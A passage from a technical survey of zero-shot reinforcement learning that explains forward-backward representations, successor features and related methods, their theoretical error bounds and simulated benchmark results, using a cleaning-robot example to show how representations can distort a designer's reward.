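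A person can combine instructions with the same arithmetic. To reach a state $g$, the agent uses $z = B(g)$. To also avoid another state, it subtracts a multiple of that state's vector, and to reach the nearer of two goals, it adds their vectors. Touati and Ollivier's agents followed paths to a goal around forbidden places that the researchers specified only after training. They did this in mazes, with a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pacman.

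The agent has to average over the same distribution of states it used in training. Suppose someone labels states with the proxy reward but takes 90% of them from room L. The task vector becomes (0.72, 0.1), the values become 14.4 and 2, and the robot turns left. This happens to be what the designer wants, but it goes against the reward they supplied. Regression would recover the reward from either sample if the reward is exactly a weighted sum of the features.

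### How FB learns

To train $F$ and $B$, the agent draws a recorded step from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, an unrelated state $s'$ from the data and a random $z$. Let $m_z(s,a,s')$ stand for the product $F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s')$, which is the predicted number of visits to $s'$ divided by that state's share of the data. In the version that Touati and colleagues tested, the agent adjusts both functions to reduce

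$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(m_z(s_t,a_t,s') - \gamma\,\bar{m}_z(s_{t+1},a',s')\right)^2\right] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[m_z(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

where $a'$ is the action that $\pi_z$ takes in $s_{t+1}$.

This loss comes from the Bellman equation for the successor measure. The squared term makes the visits to $s'$ predicted from the current state match the discounted visits predicted from the next state. The last term raises the prediction for the state the agent reached. The bar means that $\bar{m}_z$ uses copies of $F$ and $B$ that change more slowly, which makes training more stable.

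Every recorded step reaches some state, so the agent can learn from each one. By contrast, an agent that trains on a reward of 1 at a single goal may see no reward for a long time.

Doubling $F$ and halving $B$ would leave their product unchanged, so a second loss fixes the scale of $B$ and keeps its components uncorrelated. If the actions are continuous, such as forces on a robot's joints, the agent cannot compare them all, so it trains a separate network to choose an action with a high value of $F(s,a,z)^{\top}z$.

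FB is closely related to universal successor features. Touati and colleagues show that $F$ gives the successor features of $\varphi(s) = \left(\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[BB^{\top}]\right)^{-1}B(s)$. In the junction example, these features are (2, 0) in L and (0, 2) in R, and ten discounted visits give (20, 0) and (0, 20), as above. The two methods are trained differently. Successor features satisfy their Bellman equation when they and the underlying features are all zero, so the designer needs another method to produce useful features. Setting $F$ and $B$ to zero does not solve the FB equation, because the agent always visits some state.

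### What two features can express

How many features an agent needs depends on the rewards it will receive. Touati and Ollivier use the example of a ring of $n$ states, on which the agent can move one place either way or stay put. One cosine and one sine are enough for it to reach any state by the shortest route:

$$B(s) = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi s}{n},\, \sin\tfrac{2\pi s}{n}\right), \qquad F(s,a,z) = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi (s+a)}{n},\, \sin\tfrac{2\pi (s+a)}{n}\right)$$

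The action $a$ is −1, 0 or 1. To reach state $g$, the agent sets $z = B(g)$. The value of each action is then $\cos(2\pi(s+a-g)/n)$, which is highest for the action that takes the agent closest to $g$.

The hours on a clock are an example with $n = 12$. An agent at 3 whose goal is 7 gets values of 0 for moving to 4, −0.5 for staying and −0.87 for moving to 2, so it moves to 4. These values can't be real visit counts, since some are negative, but they rank the actions correctly. On an $m$-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, $2m$ features are enough.

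Reaching a single state is an easy kind of task, but two features cannot express many other rewards. Suppose the reward is 1 at even hours and −1 at odd hours. Multiplying it by $B$ and averaging over the clock gives $z = (0, 0)$, so FB assigns every action a value of zero and gives the agent no basis for choosing even hours over odd ones. Touati and Ollivier note that FB treats any reward uncorrelated with $B$ as zero.

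A correction can also have the wrong effect. Suppose a designer wants the agent to go to 7 but avoid 5, and sets a reward of 1 at 7 and −1 at 5. The combined vector $B(7) - B(5)$ equals $B(9)$, so the agent goes to 9 and stays there, although the reward at 9 is zero. More features would let the agent distinguish these hours, but the designer cannot easily tell from the task vector alone that the instruction has changed.

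Touati and Ollivier expect the forward-backward (FB) representation to learn broad patterns first, because these matter most for where an agent ends up in the long run. With 25 features, their agent often stopped right beside its goal in a small maze. The map of the agent's estimated values was much sharper with 75 features.

A designer who knows which parts of the state will matter can train $B$ on those parts alone. For Ms. Pacman, the researchers used only her position on the screen. This reserves the features for relevant differences, but the agent can't respond to a later reward that depends on anything else, such as the monsters' positions.

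### Other ways to represent states and rewards

**Hilbert representations.** HILP, the zero-shot method that Sobal and colleagues compared with their planner, organises states by travel time. Park, Kreiman and Levine (2024), in *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations*, first train a map $\varphi$ in which the distance between two states equals the smallest number of steps from one to the other. They do this by training a goal-reaching value function that has the form $-\lVert\varphi(s)-\varphi(g)\rVert$. They then draw random directions $z$ of length 1 and train a policy to maximise

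$$r_z(s,s') = \left(\varphi(s') - \varphi(s)\right)^{\top} z$$

The policy learns to travel as far as possible in each direction. To reach a goal, the agent uses the direction on the map from its current position to the goal. For a general reward, it finds the $z$ whose $r_z$ best fits the reward. Every $r_z$ is zero when the agent stays still, so none can exactly match a steady reward for remaining in room L.

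An accurate map may not exist. Distances on the map are the same in both directions, but the cleaning robot can enter room L in one step and never leave. Even when an environment's distances are the same in both directions, an accurate map may be impossible. On a ring of four states, opposite states are two steps apart, and each of the other two states is one step from both. An accurate map would have to place those other two states at the same midpoint, but they are two steps from each other. Park and colleagues accept an approximate map and use it only to define the invented rewards, not to value actions directly.

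**Functional reward encodings.** In *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2024) train an encoder to compress the reward itself. The encoder reads a set of states labelled with rewards and produces $z$. A decoder predicts the rewards of other states from $z$ alone, and a penalty limits how much unnecessary detail the encoder stores. After training the encoder, they freeze it and train a Q-function and a policy that take $z$ as an input.

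This method, FRE, does not assume that rewards are weighted sums of features, so it can encode a wider variety of them. Frans and colleagues train it on an equal mixture of three types of invented reward: rewards for reaching a random state, random weighted sums of the state's variables, and the outputs of randomly generated neural networks. A completely random reward, with no relation between one state and the next, would be impossible to compress.

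*TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to learn features by predicting its own future features. One encoder, $\varphi$, represents the state for choosing actions, and another, $\chi$, produces the features used to describe rewards. The two may need different information. For example, a robot moving through a building needs its joint angles and speeds to control its body, but its task may depend only on which room it is in.

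A predictor $T$ takes the encoded state, an action and $z$, and estimates the discounted sum of future task features under $\pi_z$. Training reduces

$$\left\lVert T(\varphi(s),a,z) - \chi(s') - \gamma\,T(\varphi(s'),a',z)\right\rVert^2$$

where $a'$ is the action of $\pi_z$ in $s'$ and the last two terms act as a fixed target. This is the Bellman equation for successor features, so the predictor approximates them. A second predictor trains $\chi$ in the same way with the two encoders' roles reversed. The policy maximises $T(\varphi(s),a,z)^{\top}z$, and a regression on $\chi$ turns a new reward into $z$.

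**Regularised latent dynamics prediction.** FB and TD-JEPA learn their features while estimating the long-run effects of many policies. Some of those policies choose actions that rarely appear in the data, and the resulting errors can degrade the features. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) avoid this by learning features using only the actions recorded in the data. Their network predicts the encodings of the next several states from an encoded state. After learning these features, they train successor features on top.

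An encoder can make prediction easy by giving every state the same encoding. If rooms L and R had the same single feature, with a value of 1, a regression on the true reward would give a weight of −0.1. The robot would value both turns at −1 and have no basis for choosing between them. Jajoo and colleagues found that common safeguards prevented a complete collapse, but the encodings of different states still became more alike during training, so they add a penalty, $\left\lVert\mathbb{E}[\varphi\varphi^{\top}] - I\right\rVert^2$, which keeps the features varied.

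**One-step FB.** In ordinary FB, the forward function and the policies depend on each other. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) trained FB on an environment like the junction, except that the agent could also stay at the start. After 100,000 updates, FB's predictions still had noticeable errors.

Their alternative learns only the successor measure of the policy that produced the data. The forward function no longer takes $z$ as an input, and the next action in the loss comes from the data instead of from $\pi_z$. This gives training a fixed target. In the same small environment, the errors fell to $10^{-7}$ or less within 40,000 updates. The agent then learns a policy that maximises $F(s,a)^{\top}z$ for random values of $z$.

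The policy is only one round of improvement better than the behaviour in the data, which may not be enough. Suppose the cleaning robot collected data by tossing a coin at every junction. At one junction, the first door leads to a room worth 0.5 per step. The second door leads to another junction, which has no reward, where the robot can enter a room worth 1 per step or a room worth −1 per step. The first door has a value of 5. The second has a value of 0 in the data, because the coin leads to the two rooms equally often, so the robot takes the first door. But if it took the second door and then chose the better room, it would earn 9. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their policies may be suboptimal when the best behaviour takes several rounds of improvement to find.

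### Training on invented rewards

A library of policies with successor features can be reward-free in the strict sense used by Di Ventura and colleagues, because learning where each policy leads requires no reward of any kind. The Proto Successor Measure is also reward-free. It expresses the successor measure of any policy as

$$m^{\pi}(s,a,s^+) = \Phi(s,a,s^+)^{\top} y + b(s,a,s^+)$$

where $m^{\pi}$ is the successor measure divided by the data distribution. $\Phi$ and $b$ are the same for all policies, and only the weights $y$ differ. For each new reward, the agent has to search for the weights that give the highest return, while ruling out any that imply a negative number of visits.

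Most of the other methods avoid this search by training on invented rewards, which makes them pseudo reward-free. They identify each policy by a task vector $z$, and training $\pi_z$ requires improving it for the reward that $z$ represents. For example, the cleaning robot can draw $z = (x, y)$ at random and learn to turn left whenever $x$ is larger than $y$. This prepares it for both the proxy and the true reward before anyone has written either.

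| Method | Rewards invented during training | How a new reward selects a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Successor features with a policy library | None required | Compares the library's values |
| Proto Successor Measure | None | Searches for weights $y$ |
| Universal successor features | Random weighted sums of given features | Regression |
| FB | Random weighted sums of learned features | Average of reward times $B$ |
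| HILP | Movement in random directions | Regression, or the direction to a goal |
| FRE | Goals, weighted sums and random networks | Encoder reads labelled states |
| TD-JEPA | Random weighted sums of learned features | Regression |
| Regularised latent dynamics prediction | None for the features, then random weighted sums | Regression |
| One-step FB | None for the visits, then random weighted sums | Average of reward times $B$ |

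*Hitting Time Isomorphism for Multi-Stage Planning with Foundation Policies* (2026) describes FB as reward-free in the usual sense but gives HILP a stricter label, "unsupervised policy training", because HILP's policies learn directions instead of tasks. The distinction seems to matter little for reward misspecification, since both methods train policies to maximise rewards that contain no information about what a designer will later want.

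Invented rewards can't pass on a designer's mistake, because the designer didn't write them, but they do affect which tasks the agent learns well. Park and colleagues observe that any finite description of tasks must favour some over others, and HILP favours those that depend on travel over long distances. Frans and colleagues suggest adjusting their mixture of rewards when the designer knows something about future tasks. This may improve performance on the tasks the designer expects, but a reward corrected for an unexpected fault could still be unlike any the agent has practised.

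## What the mathematics guarantees and what it rules out

With perfect training, a zero-shot agent can be optimal on rewards it has never seen. Universal successor features achieve this for any reward that is a weighted sum of their features, and an exact forward-backward representation (FB) achieves it for any bounded reward. No practical agent meets these conditions exactly. Much of the theory is therefore about how much performance an agent loses when it doesn't meet them.

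### Conditions for optimal behaviour

With successor features, if the reward is exactly $\varphi(s)^{\top}w$, regression recovers $w$, and the agent has already trained a policy to maximise that reward. That policy is optimal if the agent has learned its successor features correctly.

Touati and Ollivier proved that, for any reward $r$, the FB policy for $z_r$ is optimal if training makes $F^{\top}B$ reproduce the successor measure exactly for every task vector. The training data must also cover every state the agent can reach, because otherwise an exact representation may not exist. With finitely many states and actions, one exists if the number of features, $d$, is at least the number of state-action pairs.

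An approximate FB still gives a guarantee. Suppose that, for the policy the agent selects, the predicted visits to each state, divided by that state's share of the data, are wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ on average over the data, whatever the starting state and action. The selected policy then loses at most

$$\frac{3\,\varepsilon\,\lVert r \rVert_{\infty}}{1-\gamma}$$

compared with the best possible return, where $\lVert r \rVert_{\infty}$ is the largest reward in absolute size. With $\gamma = 0.9$ there are ten discounted visits in total, so an error of 1% of them means $\varepsilon = 0.1$. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the loss is at most 3, out of a possible range of 20. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same 1% error gives a bound of 300 when returns can differ by only 200, so the theorem promises nothing. Designers also can't measure $\varepsilon$ in practice, because they don't know the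 true successor measure.

### How many features an exact representation needs

Zheng and colleagues proved that this number of features is necessary as well as sufficient. For a fixed policy, the successor measure is a square table with a row for each current state-action pair and a column for each future one. If $P^{\pi}$ is the table of one-step probabilities under the policy, then

$$M^{\pi} = \left(I - \gamma P^{\pi}\right)^{-1}$$

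up to a constant. This table is the inverse of another, so none of its rows is a weighted sum of the others. A product of two representations with $d$ features has at most $d$ independent rows, so $d$ can't be smaller than the number of pairs.

A clock with 12 hours and three actions has 36 state-action pairs, so an exact FB representation needs 36 features, although two are enough to reach any single hour. A physical robot has infinitely many states and would need infinitely many features. Zheng and colleagues used 50 or 128 in their benchmark tests. A larger neural network doesn't remove this limit, because the task vector is too short to represent every reward.

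Whenever $d$ is too small, $B$ maps some non-zero reward to a task vector of zeros, so FB predicts a value of zero for every action. Zheng and colleagues use this to show that the error can be arbitrarily large, since multiplying that reward by 1,000 also multiplies the error by 1,000. This is less serious than it sounds, because scaling a reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. The practical problem is that the agent can't tell which action is better, just as it had no way to choose even hours over odd ones in the clock example.

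The limit also applies to predicting every visit exactly, which is more than an agent needs to act well. Touati and Ollivier describe an extension that adds a term $\bar{m}$ to $F^{\top}B$. This term doesn't depend on the current action, so it can't affect which action is best, and $F$ and $B$ only have to represent the differences between actions.

With this change, the cleaning robot needs only one feature to act optimally under any reward for the two rooms. Let $B$ be 1 in room L and −1 in room R, let $F$ be 10 for turning left and −10 for turning right, and let $\bar{m}$ be 10. With half the data from each room, the true reward gives $z = 0.5 \times 0.8 - 0.5 \times (-1) = 0.9$. The product $Fz$ is 9 for left and −9 for right, and the extra term subtracts 1 from both, which gives the correct values of 8 and −10. The proxy gives $z = -0.1$ and the correct values of 8 and 10. In larger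 environments, the number of features saved depends on how many differences between actions matter.

### Whether training converges

Even with enough features, training has to find the right functions. A standard proof shows that it will for a fixed policy. Each update based on the Bellman equation multiplies the largest difference between any two sets of predictions by at most $\gamma$, so every starting guess approaches the same answer. With $\gamma = 0.9$, predictions that differ by at most 10 differ by at most 9 after one update and 8.1 after two.

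Zheng and colleagues proved that this argument fails for FB, because each update also changes the policies whose visits FB is trained to predict. The cleaning robot illustrates their proof. In its original two-feature FB, $F$ was (20, 0) for left and (0, 20) for right, while $B$ was (1, 0) for room L and (0, 1) for room R. Swapping the two entries in all four lists leaves every product of $F$ and $B$ unchanged, so the two versions make identical predictions. But for the task vector (0.4, −0.5), the robot turns left with the original version and right with the swapped one.

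Suppose the robot starts in a corridor that leads to the junction. After one more update for this task vector, the original version predicts visits to room L from the corridor, and the swapped version predicts visits to room R. The difference between the two versions was zero before the update and is now larger, which the standard proof doesn't allow. Both versions are valid, because the swapped $B$ would encode the true reward as (−0.5, 0.4) and the robot would still turn left at the junction. The proof fails here because it requires a single answer, and many are equally good.

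Zheng and colleagues trained FB on a small world like the junction, with three states and three actions. They gave FB nine features, one for each state-action pair, and calculated the correct visits exactly, so FB lacked neither features nor data. The squared error in its predictions still ended at about 0.04, and its policies differed slightly from the optimal ones.

They also checked a property that any correct solution must have. If a designer doubles every reward and adds a constant, the best policy stays the same and the predicted values should change by the same rule. FB's predictions deviated from this rule by about $10^{-4}$, compared with $5 \times 10^{-9}$ for one-step FB, their simplified method. FB's errors persisted with different learning rates, training losses and network designs, and in an environment with five states arranged in a ring.

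However, one-step FB was easier to fit because its target was one fixed table of visits, while FB's neural network had to predict the visits of a different policy for each task vector. Some of FB's remaining error may come from the difficulty of fitting so many policies rather than from a failure to converge. Zheng and colleagues say they haven't proved that FB fails to converge in general, and whether it does remains an open problem.

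### Three sources of error

Di Ventura and colleagues divide a zero-shot agent's losses into three parts. *Approximation error* comes from learning the wrong long-run predictions, for example because data is limited. *Inference error* comes from choosing a suboptimal policy, for example because the agent's library of policies doesn't contain the best one. *Reward error* comes from encoding the reward, and includes the reward projection error of successor features.

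For universal successor features, the return lost is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left\lVert r - \varphi^{\top}z\right\rVert_{\infty} + \lVert z\rVert\,\left\lVert \psi - \tilde{\psi}\right\rVert_{\infty}$$

where $\tilde{\psi}$ is the learned version of the successor features $\psi$. The left-hand term is the reward error and the right-hand term is the approximation error. A library of policies adds an inference error that grows with the distance between the new task vector and the nearest one in the library.

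The bound for FB has no separate term for reward error, largely because of how the errors are classified. If FB has too few features to represent a reward, the resulting error appears in the factorised successor measure. Di Ventura and colleagues count this as inference error, though they acknowledge that inference error and reward error are closely related. A designer's correction can still be lost this way, whichever name the error is given.

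They calculated the errors in Four Rooms, a small grid world with 104 squares, four actions and no randomness. For the methods based on successor features, they divided the grid into blocks and gave each block one feature. Four-by-four blocks need nine features, two-by-two blocks need 36, and single squares need 104. With one feature per block, a method has to give every square in the block the same reward. If a block has 16 squares and only one carries a reward of 1, regression on evenly sampled squares gives each square 1/16.

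The table describes how the errors changed as the number of features increased.

| Method | Inference error | Reward error | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor features with a policy library | Rises when the number of policies is fixed | Falls to zero | Smallest of the three methods |
| Universal successor features | None | Falls to zero | Larger, and rises |
| FB | Main source of error, but falls | None listed separately | Larger, and rises |

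All three methods had similar total error. More features let an agent express more rewards but also give it more kinds of tasks to learn. Rewards far from those in training also caused inference error for the library and approximation error for the other two methods.

This calculation covers one very small world, and FB wasn't trained in the usual way. Di Ventura and colleagues computed $B$ directly from the successor measures of the training policies, which no one could do for a robot. The results illustrate the trade-off but don't show which method will work best elsewhere.

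### When the representation changes the reward

Reward error can weaken the case for learning the environment first, which assumes that a designer can correct a reward by supplying a new one. Suppose the cleaning robot again has a single feature, equal to 1 in both rooms. With equal data from each room, regression turns the faulty proxy (0.8, 1) into 0.9 in both rooms, and the corrected reward (0.8, −1) into −0.1 in both. The correction changes the task vector, but the robot still values both turns equally, so the correction is lost.

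The robot is now optimising a new proxy that its own representation created. Even if the designer has removed every error from the written reward, the reconstructed reward the robot acts on can still rank behaviours differently from the true reward. Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackable rewards also applies to the reconstructed and true rewards. Comparing the written and reconstructed rewards on sample states would reveal the problem, but inspecting the written reward alone would not.

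The reward term in Di Ventura and colleagues' bound measures how much the robot can lose by acting on the reconstructed reward. That reward is wrong by 0.9 per step in each room, so over ten discounted visits the robot undervalues turning left by 9 and overvalues turning right by 9. It can therefore lose at most 18, and it loses exactly that if it breaks the tie by turning right.

Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, give a bound that also takes the robot's behaviour into account:

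$$V_r^{\pi_r} - V_r^{\pi_{\hat{r}}} \le \lVert \Delta M\rVert_1\,\lVert\Delta r\rVert_{\infty}$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the reconstructed reward, $\pi_r$ and $\pi_{\hat{r}}$ are the best policies for $r$ and $\hat{r}$, and $\lVert\Delta r\rVert_{\infty}$ is the largest difference between the two rewards. $\lVert\Delta M\rVert_1$ is the total difference between the two policies' visits. If the robot turns right, it makes ten too few visits to room L and ten too many to room R, and $20 \times 0.9$ is again 18. If it happens to turn left, the visits match and the loss is zero, although the reconstructed reward is just as wrong.

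A small average error in the reward therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Least-squares regression minimises the average squared error, so common states can outweigh rare ones that matter more. Suppose 99 ordinary states have a feature of 1 and a reward of 0.1, and one goal state has a feature of −1 and a reward of 1. Regression gives a weight of 0.089, which makes the reconstructed reward 0.089 for the ordinary states and −0.089 for the goal. The goal has the highest true reward but the lowest reconstructed reward.

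Tu and colleagues start with the task vector from the regression and adjust it. They split the sampled states into high-reward and low-reward groups, push the groups' reconstructed rewards apart, and penalise large departures from the original fit. Their reason is that rewards that rank states similarly tend to produce similar state visits, which they describe as an observation, not a theorem.

The adjustment may help less with penalties. If only the goal is in the high-reward group, a harmless square and a dangerous one are both in the low-reward group, and the adjustment isn't designed to distinguish them. It also can't help the robot whose single feature has the same value in both rooms, because every task vector gives the two rooms the same reward.

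### The cost of exploring without a reward

All these bounds take the data as given. Touati and Ollivier say that FB does not solve exploration and needs a good way of collecting data. Jin and colleagues studied this problem in environments with finitely many states and proved tight bounds on how much reward-free data is needed to later compute a nearly optimal policy for any reward.

The cleaning robot needs more data when it doesn't know the reward. Suppose, for example, that a button sends it to one of 100 rooms, each with the same probability. If the robot knows that 50 particular rooms have a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, it only has to estimate how often it lands in one of the 50. After 10,000 presses, its estimate will be off by about 0.004 on average.

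If the reward is unknown, the robot has to estimate 100 probabilities. Some estimates will be slightly too high and others slightly too low. If the reward turns out to be 1 in exactly the rooms whose probabilities were overestimated, and 0 elsewhere, the robot's estimate of the expected reward will be off by about 0.04. Reducing that error to 0.004 takes about a million presses, 100 times as many as before.

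Few designers would pick that reward by chance. But a guarantee for every reward has to cover it.

Knowing something about future rewards reduces the exploration needed. If the 100 rooms are spread evenly over ten floors and the reward will depend only on the floor, the robot has ten probabilities to estimate and needs about 90,000 presses. This reduction is only safe if the designer is right about what later rewards will depend on.

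### Training for a chosen range of rewards

Researchers usually judge zero-shot agents by their average return on a set of test tasks, but they can't train for that average because they don't know the tasks in advance. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, proposes choosing a *prior* $\beta$, a probability distribution over possible rewards, and training the agent to maximise

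$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim \beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\left[V_r^{\pi_{\Phi(r)}}(s_0)\right]$$

where $\Phi(r)$ is the task vector for reward $r$ and $s_0$ is the starting state. This trains the encoding and the policies for the same goal. Ollivier proved that it is possible for several broad priors:

- **White noise:** the reward in each state is independent of the reward in every other state.
- **Dirichlet:** states that follow one another in the data tend to have similar rewards.
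- **Random goals:** one state has a reward and the rest have none.
- **Scattered rewards:** several states have random weights, which can be positive or negative.

An agent can also train on a mixture of these priors. Training with the white-noise and Dirichlet priors doesn't require drawing individual rewards, which would be impossible for white noise over a continuous range of states.

Successor features already rely on a prior over rewards, though designers may not realise it. Ollivier proved that if rewards are white noise, the right strategy on average is to follow the best policy for the reward reconstructed by the regression. White noise is a strange assumption for most practical tasks, since a designer who dislikes dust on one floor tile probably dislikes it on the next. A correction such as "stay away from these three places" looks more like a scattered reward with negative weights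 than white noise.

The white-noise objective is almost identical to that of VISR, an earlier method that learns features by encouraging its policies to specialise. This gives VISR's design a justification its inventors didn't have in mind. Ollivier also warns that training only on dense Gaussian priors, such as white noise, can produce unexpectedly narrow features, which is a good reason to include sparse rewards in the mixture.

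Under any prior, some different rewards must share a task vector. Ollivier proved that the best policy for each task vector maximises the average of those rewards, weighted by the prior. An agent following this policy doesn't hedge between the rewards or plan for the worst case, unlike the cautious robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' experiments.

Suppose the cleaning robot assigns the faulty proxy and the true reward the same task vector. If the prior treats them as equally likely, their average is 0.8 in room L and 0 in room R, so the robot turns left whichever one it receives. If the prior makes the proxy more than nine times as likely as the true reward, the average in room R exceeds 0.8, and the robot turns right even when the designer supplies the true reward.

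## Results on unseen rewards in simulated benchmarks

The theorems put an upper bound on how much an agent could lose on an unseen reward. To estimate how much it usually loses, researchers run agents in simulation and measure the total reward they collect on reward functions that weren't used in training.

### Zero-shot agents against supervised ones

Touati and colleagues compared FB with ten versions of successor features that differed in how the agent learned its features. They tested the methods on 13 tasks from four environments. The agent had to reach goals in a maze in one environment. In the others, it controlled a two-legged walker, a cheetah or a four-legged robot (the quadruped), with tasks such as standing, walking, running, jumping and flipping.

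The training data came from ExORL, a collection of recordings in which exploration algorithms moved these bodies without a task. The researchers used three datasets, each from a different exploration algorithm, and ran every combination of method, task and dataset with ten random seeds.

On average, FB earned 81% of the supervised baseline's reward, and 85% on its best dataset. Laplacian features came second with 74%. These features change little from one state to the next but differ widely across the environment. No other method did well on all the tasks and datasets.

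Some of the failures are easy to explain. In the maze, the state was just the agent's position, so networks trained to compress the state or predict the next one had little to learn. A weighted sum of the two coordinates is always highest at an edge of the maze, so successor features built on the coordinates can't direct the agent to a goal in the middle.

The supervised baseline was TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For each task and dataset, the researchers divided the zero-shot agent's return by TD3's, then averaged the ratios over tasks and environments. The resulting percentage estimates how much an agent loses by not knowing the reward in advance, given the same data.

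An agent's score as a percentage of TD3's reward doesn't measure whether its behaviour is good. If TD3 earns 100 out of a possible 1,000 and the zero-shot agent earns 90, the score is 90%, although both agents are failing. One dataset was so poor for the quadruped that TD3 did badly on all four quadruped tasks. Averaging can also hide a failure in one environment, since an agent that matches TD3 in three environments but manages only 24% in the fourth still averages 81%. On the quadruped, successor features did well even when the underlying features came from an untrained network, so a high score there is weak evidence that an agent has learned anything useful about its environment.

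### Scores in 2026

Zheng and colleagues reimplemented seven methods and tested them on ten groups of tasks. Four groups came from ExORL, including one in which a robot arm called Jaco must reach a given point. The other six came from OGBench, where a four-legged "ant" walks through mazes and a robot arm moves cubes, drawers and windows. The table gives average returns for the ExORL tasks and success rates for OGBench. It omits two of the methods and two groups of tasks in which the agent saw only images. ICVF learns its features by predicting which states an agent would reach when pursuing various goals.

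| Tasks | Best possible | ICVF | HILP | TD-JEPA | FB | One-step FB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 1,000 | 619 | 393 | 316 | 400 | 379 |
| Cheetah | 1,000 | 187 | 116 | 185 | 271 | 378 |
| Quadruped | 1,000 | 546 | 352 | 461 | 246 | 645 |
| Jaco arm | 250 | 23 | 20 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Ant in a large maze | 100% | 23% | 34% | 14% | 25% | 30% |
| Ant in a maze with teleporters | 100% | 29% | 19% | 4% | 16% | 11% |
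| Moving one cube | 100% | 13% | 30% | 8% | 2% | 3% |
| Drawer, window and cube | 100% | 8% | 19% | 6% | 6% | 8% |

The best scores for walking and running are fairly high, but no method is best on every task. ICVF is well ahead on the walker but scores half as much as one-step FB on the cheetah. HILP is weak on the cheetah but has the highest success rate on three of the four OGBench rows. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because all OGBench tasks involve reaching a goal, and HILP and ICVF explicitly learn something like the distance to a goal.

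The best score on the Jaco arm is only 9% of the maximum. The arm's reward is *sparse*, meaning the agent earns nothing until it is near the target, whereas the walking and running rewards change with almost every movement. This weakens the argument that pretrained agents need fewer hints in their rewards, because these agents did worst on a reward with no hints. In the OGBench tests, the researchers also encoded each task with a "semi-sparse" reward instead of the plain success signal they used for scoring.

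Bagatella and colleagues' paper on TD-JEPA provides a larger comparison. Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) reproduce its scores for eight methods and add their own, ABI. The tests cover 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, whose simulated bodies ExORL uses, and 45 from OGBench. The table shows six of the eight methods and two versions of ABI.

| Method | DeepMind Control, average return | OGBench, average success |
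|---|---|---|
| TD-JEPA | 661 | 38.0% |
| FB | 648 | 39.0% |
| HILP | 620 | 38.0% |
| ICVF | 619 | 30.9% |
| Regularised latent dynamics prediction | 610 | 27.1% |
| Laplacian features | 591 | 14.8% |
| ABI, choosing among proposals | 573 | 38.6% |
| ABI, also adjusting the proposals | 655 | 31.6% |

On the DeepMind Control tasks, TD-JEPA scores only 12% higher than Laplacian features. FB, a 2021 method, scores 2% lower than TD-JEPA on these tasks and has the highest OGBench average, so four years of new feature-learning methods have not improved these averages much. Jajoo and colleagues present regularised latent dynamics prediction as a simple method that matches or beats complicated ones. These scores support their claim for locomotion but not for OGBench.

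Results on single datasets vary much more than the averages. HILP moved one cube successfully in 74% of trials and TD-JEPA in 34%. In a large maze where the data contains only short paths that the agent has to join together, HILP succeeded in 12% of trials and TD-JEPA in 41%. With two cubes, HILP succeeded in 20% of trials, and no other method in the table exceeded 5%.

Neither comparison includes a supervised baseline trained on each task, so there is no current equivalent of FB's 81%.

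### Separating judgement from action

Most zero-shot agents learn to value and choose actions at the same time, but Actor-Free Behavior-Induced Representations (ABI) learns only to value them. During pretraining, it learns where a sequence of eight actions leads if the agent then behaves as it did in the data. A separate network learns to imitate the data. At each step of a task, this network generates 16 sequences, ABI scores them under the new reward, and the agent carries out the first action of the highest-scoring sequence.

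The imitator alone earned an average of 58 on the DeepMind Control tasks and succeeded in 3% of OGBench trials. Those figures rose to 573 and 38.6% when ABI chose among the imitator's proposals. Pretraining ABI for the DeepMind Control tasks took 128 million samples, compared with about 3 billion for TD-JEPA.

ABI's higher score of 655 comes from a version that also adjusts the proposed actions to raise their predicted value. The researchers tuned the strength of this adjustment for each task using trial episodes of that task, and someone with a new reward would have to do the same. Using one strength for every task gave 645, so tuning it separately made little difference. On OGBench the adjustment hurt performance because the benchmark's data covers a narrower range of behaviour, and the adjusted actions were often unlike any in the data.

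ABI does no training after the reward is known, but it compares candidate sequences at every step, which makes it more like a planner than Touati and colleagues' definition of zero-shot learning allows.

To test whether ABI's value estimates were better, Yao and colleagues had each method choose among the same 16 proposals. On the DeepMind Control tasks, ABI's choices earned only slightly more than TD-JEPA's (573 versus 556), but on OGBench ABI's success rate was 38.6%, compared with 16.7% for TD-JEPA. Using ABI to choose among 16 actions proposed by TD-JEPA's own trained policy raised that policy's OGBench success rate from 30.3% to 39.7%, while choosing at random gave 31.7%. TD-JEPA's policy must therefore often have had a better action available than the one it took.

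The comparison changes when agents see only images. TD-JEPA scored 629 on the DeepMind Control tasks and 41.3% on OGBench, close to or above its scores with exact state measurements. ABI fell to 348 and 32.4%, but it was still better at moving objects with a robot arm, succeeding in 37.0% of trials compared with 21.9% for TD-JEPA.

### Choosing what to practise

Zero-shot agents usually train on task vectors drawn at random from all directions. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, argue that much of this training is wasted because an agent's behaviour may affect only some combinations of its features. As the number of features grows, a random task vector puts most of its weight on combinations that behaviour doesn't affect. Every behaviour then earns about the same return, so the agent learns little about which behaviours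 are better.

Suppose the cleaning robot has 100 features, one for each of the two rooms and 98 that are the same whether it turns left or right. A random task vector of length 1 gives each feature a weight of about 0.1, compared with about 0.7 with only the two room features. The difference in return between turning left and right is then about seven times smaller, and training errors can easily exceed it.

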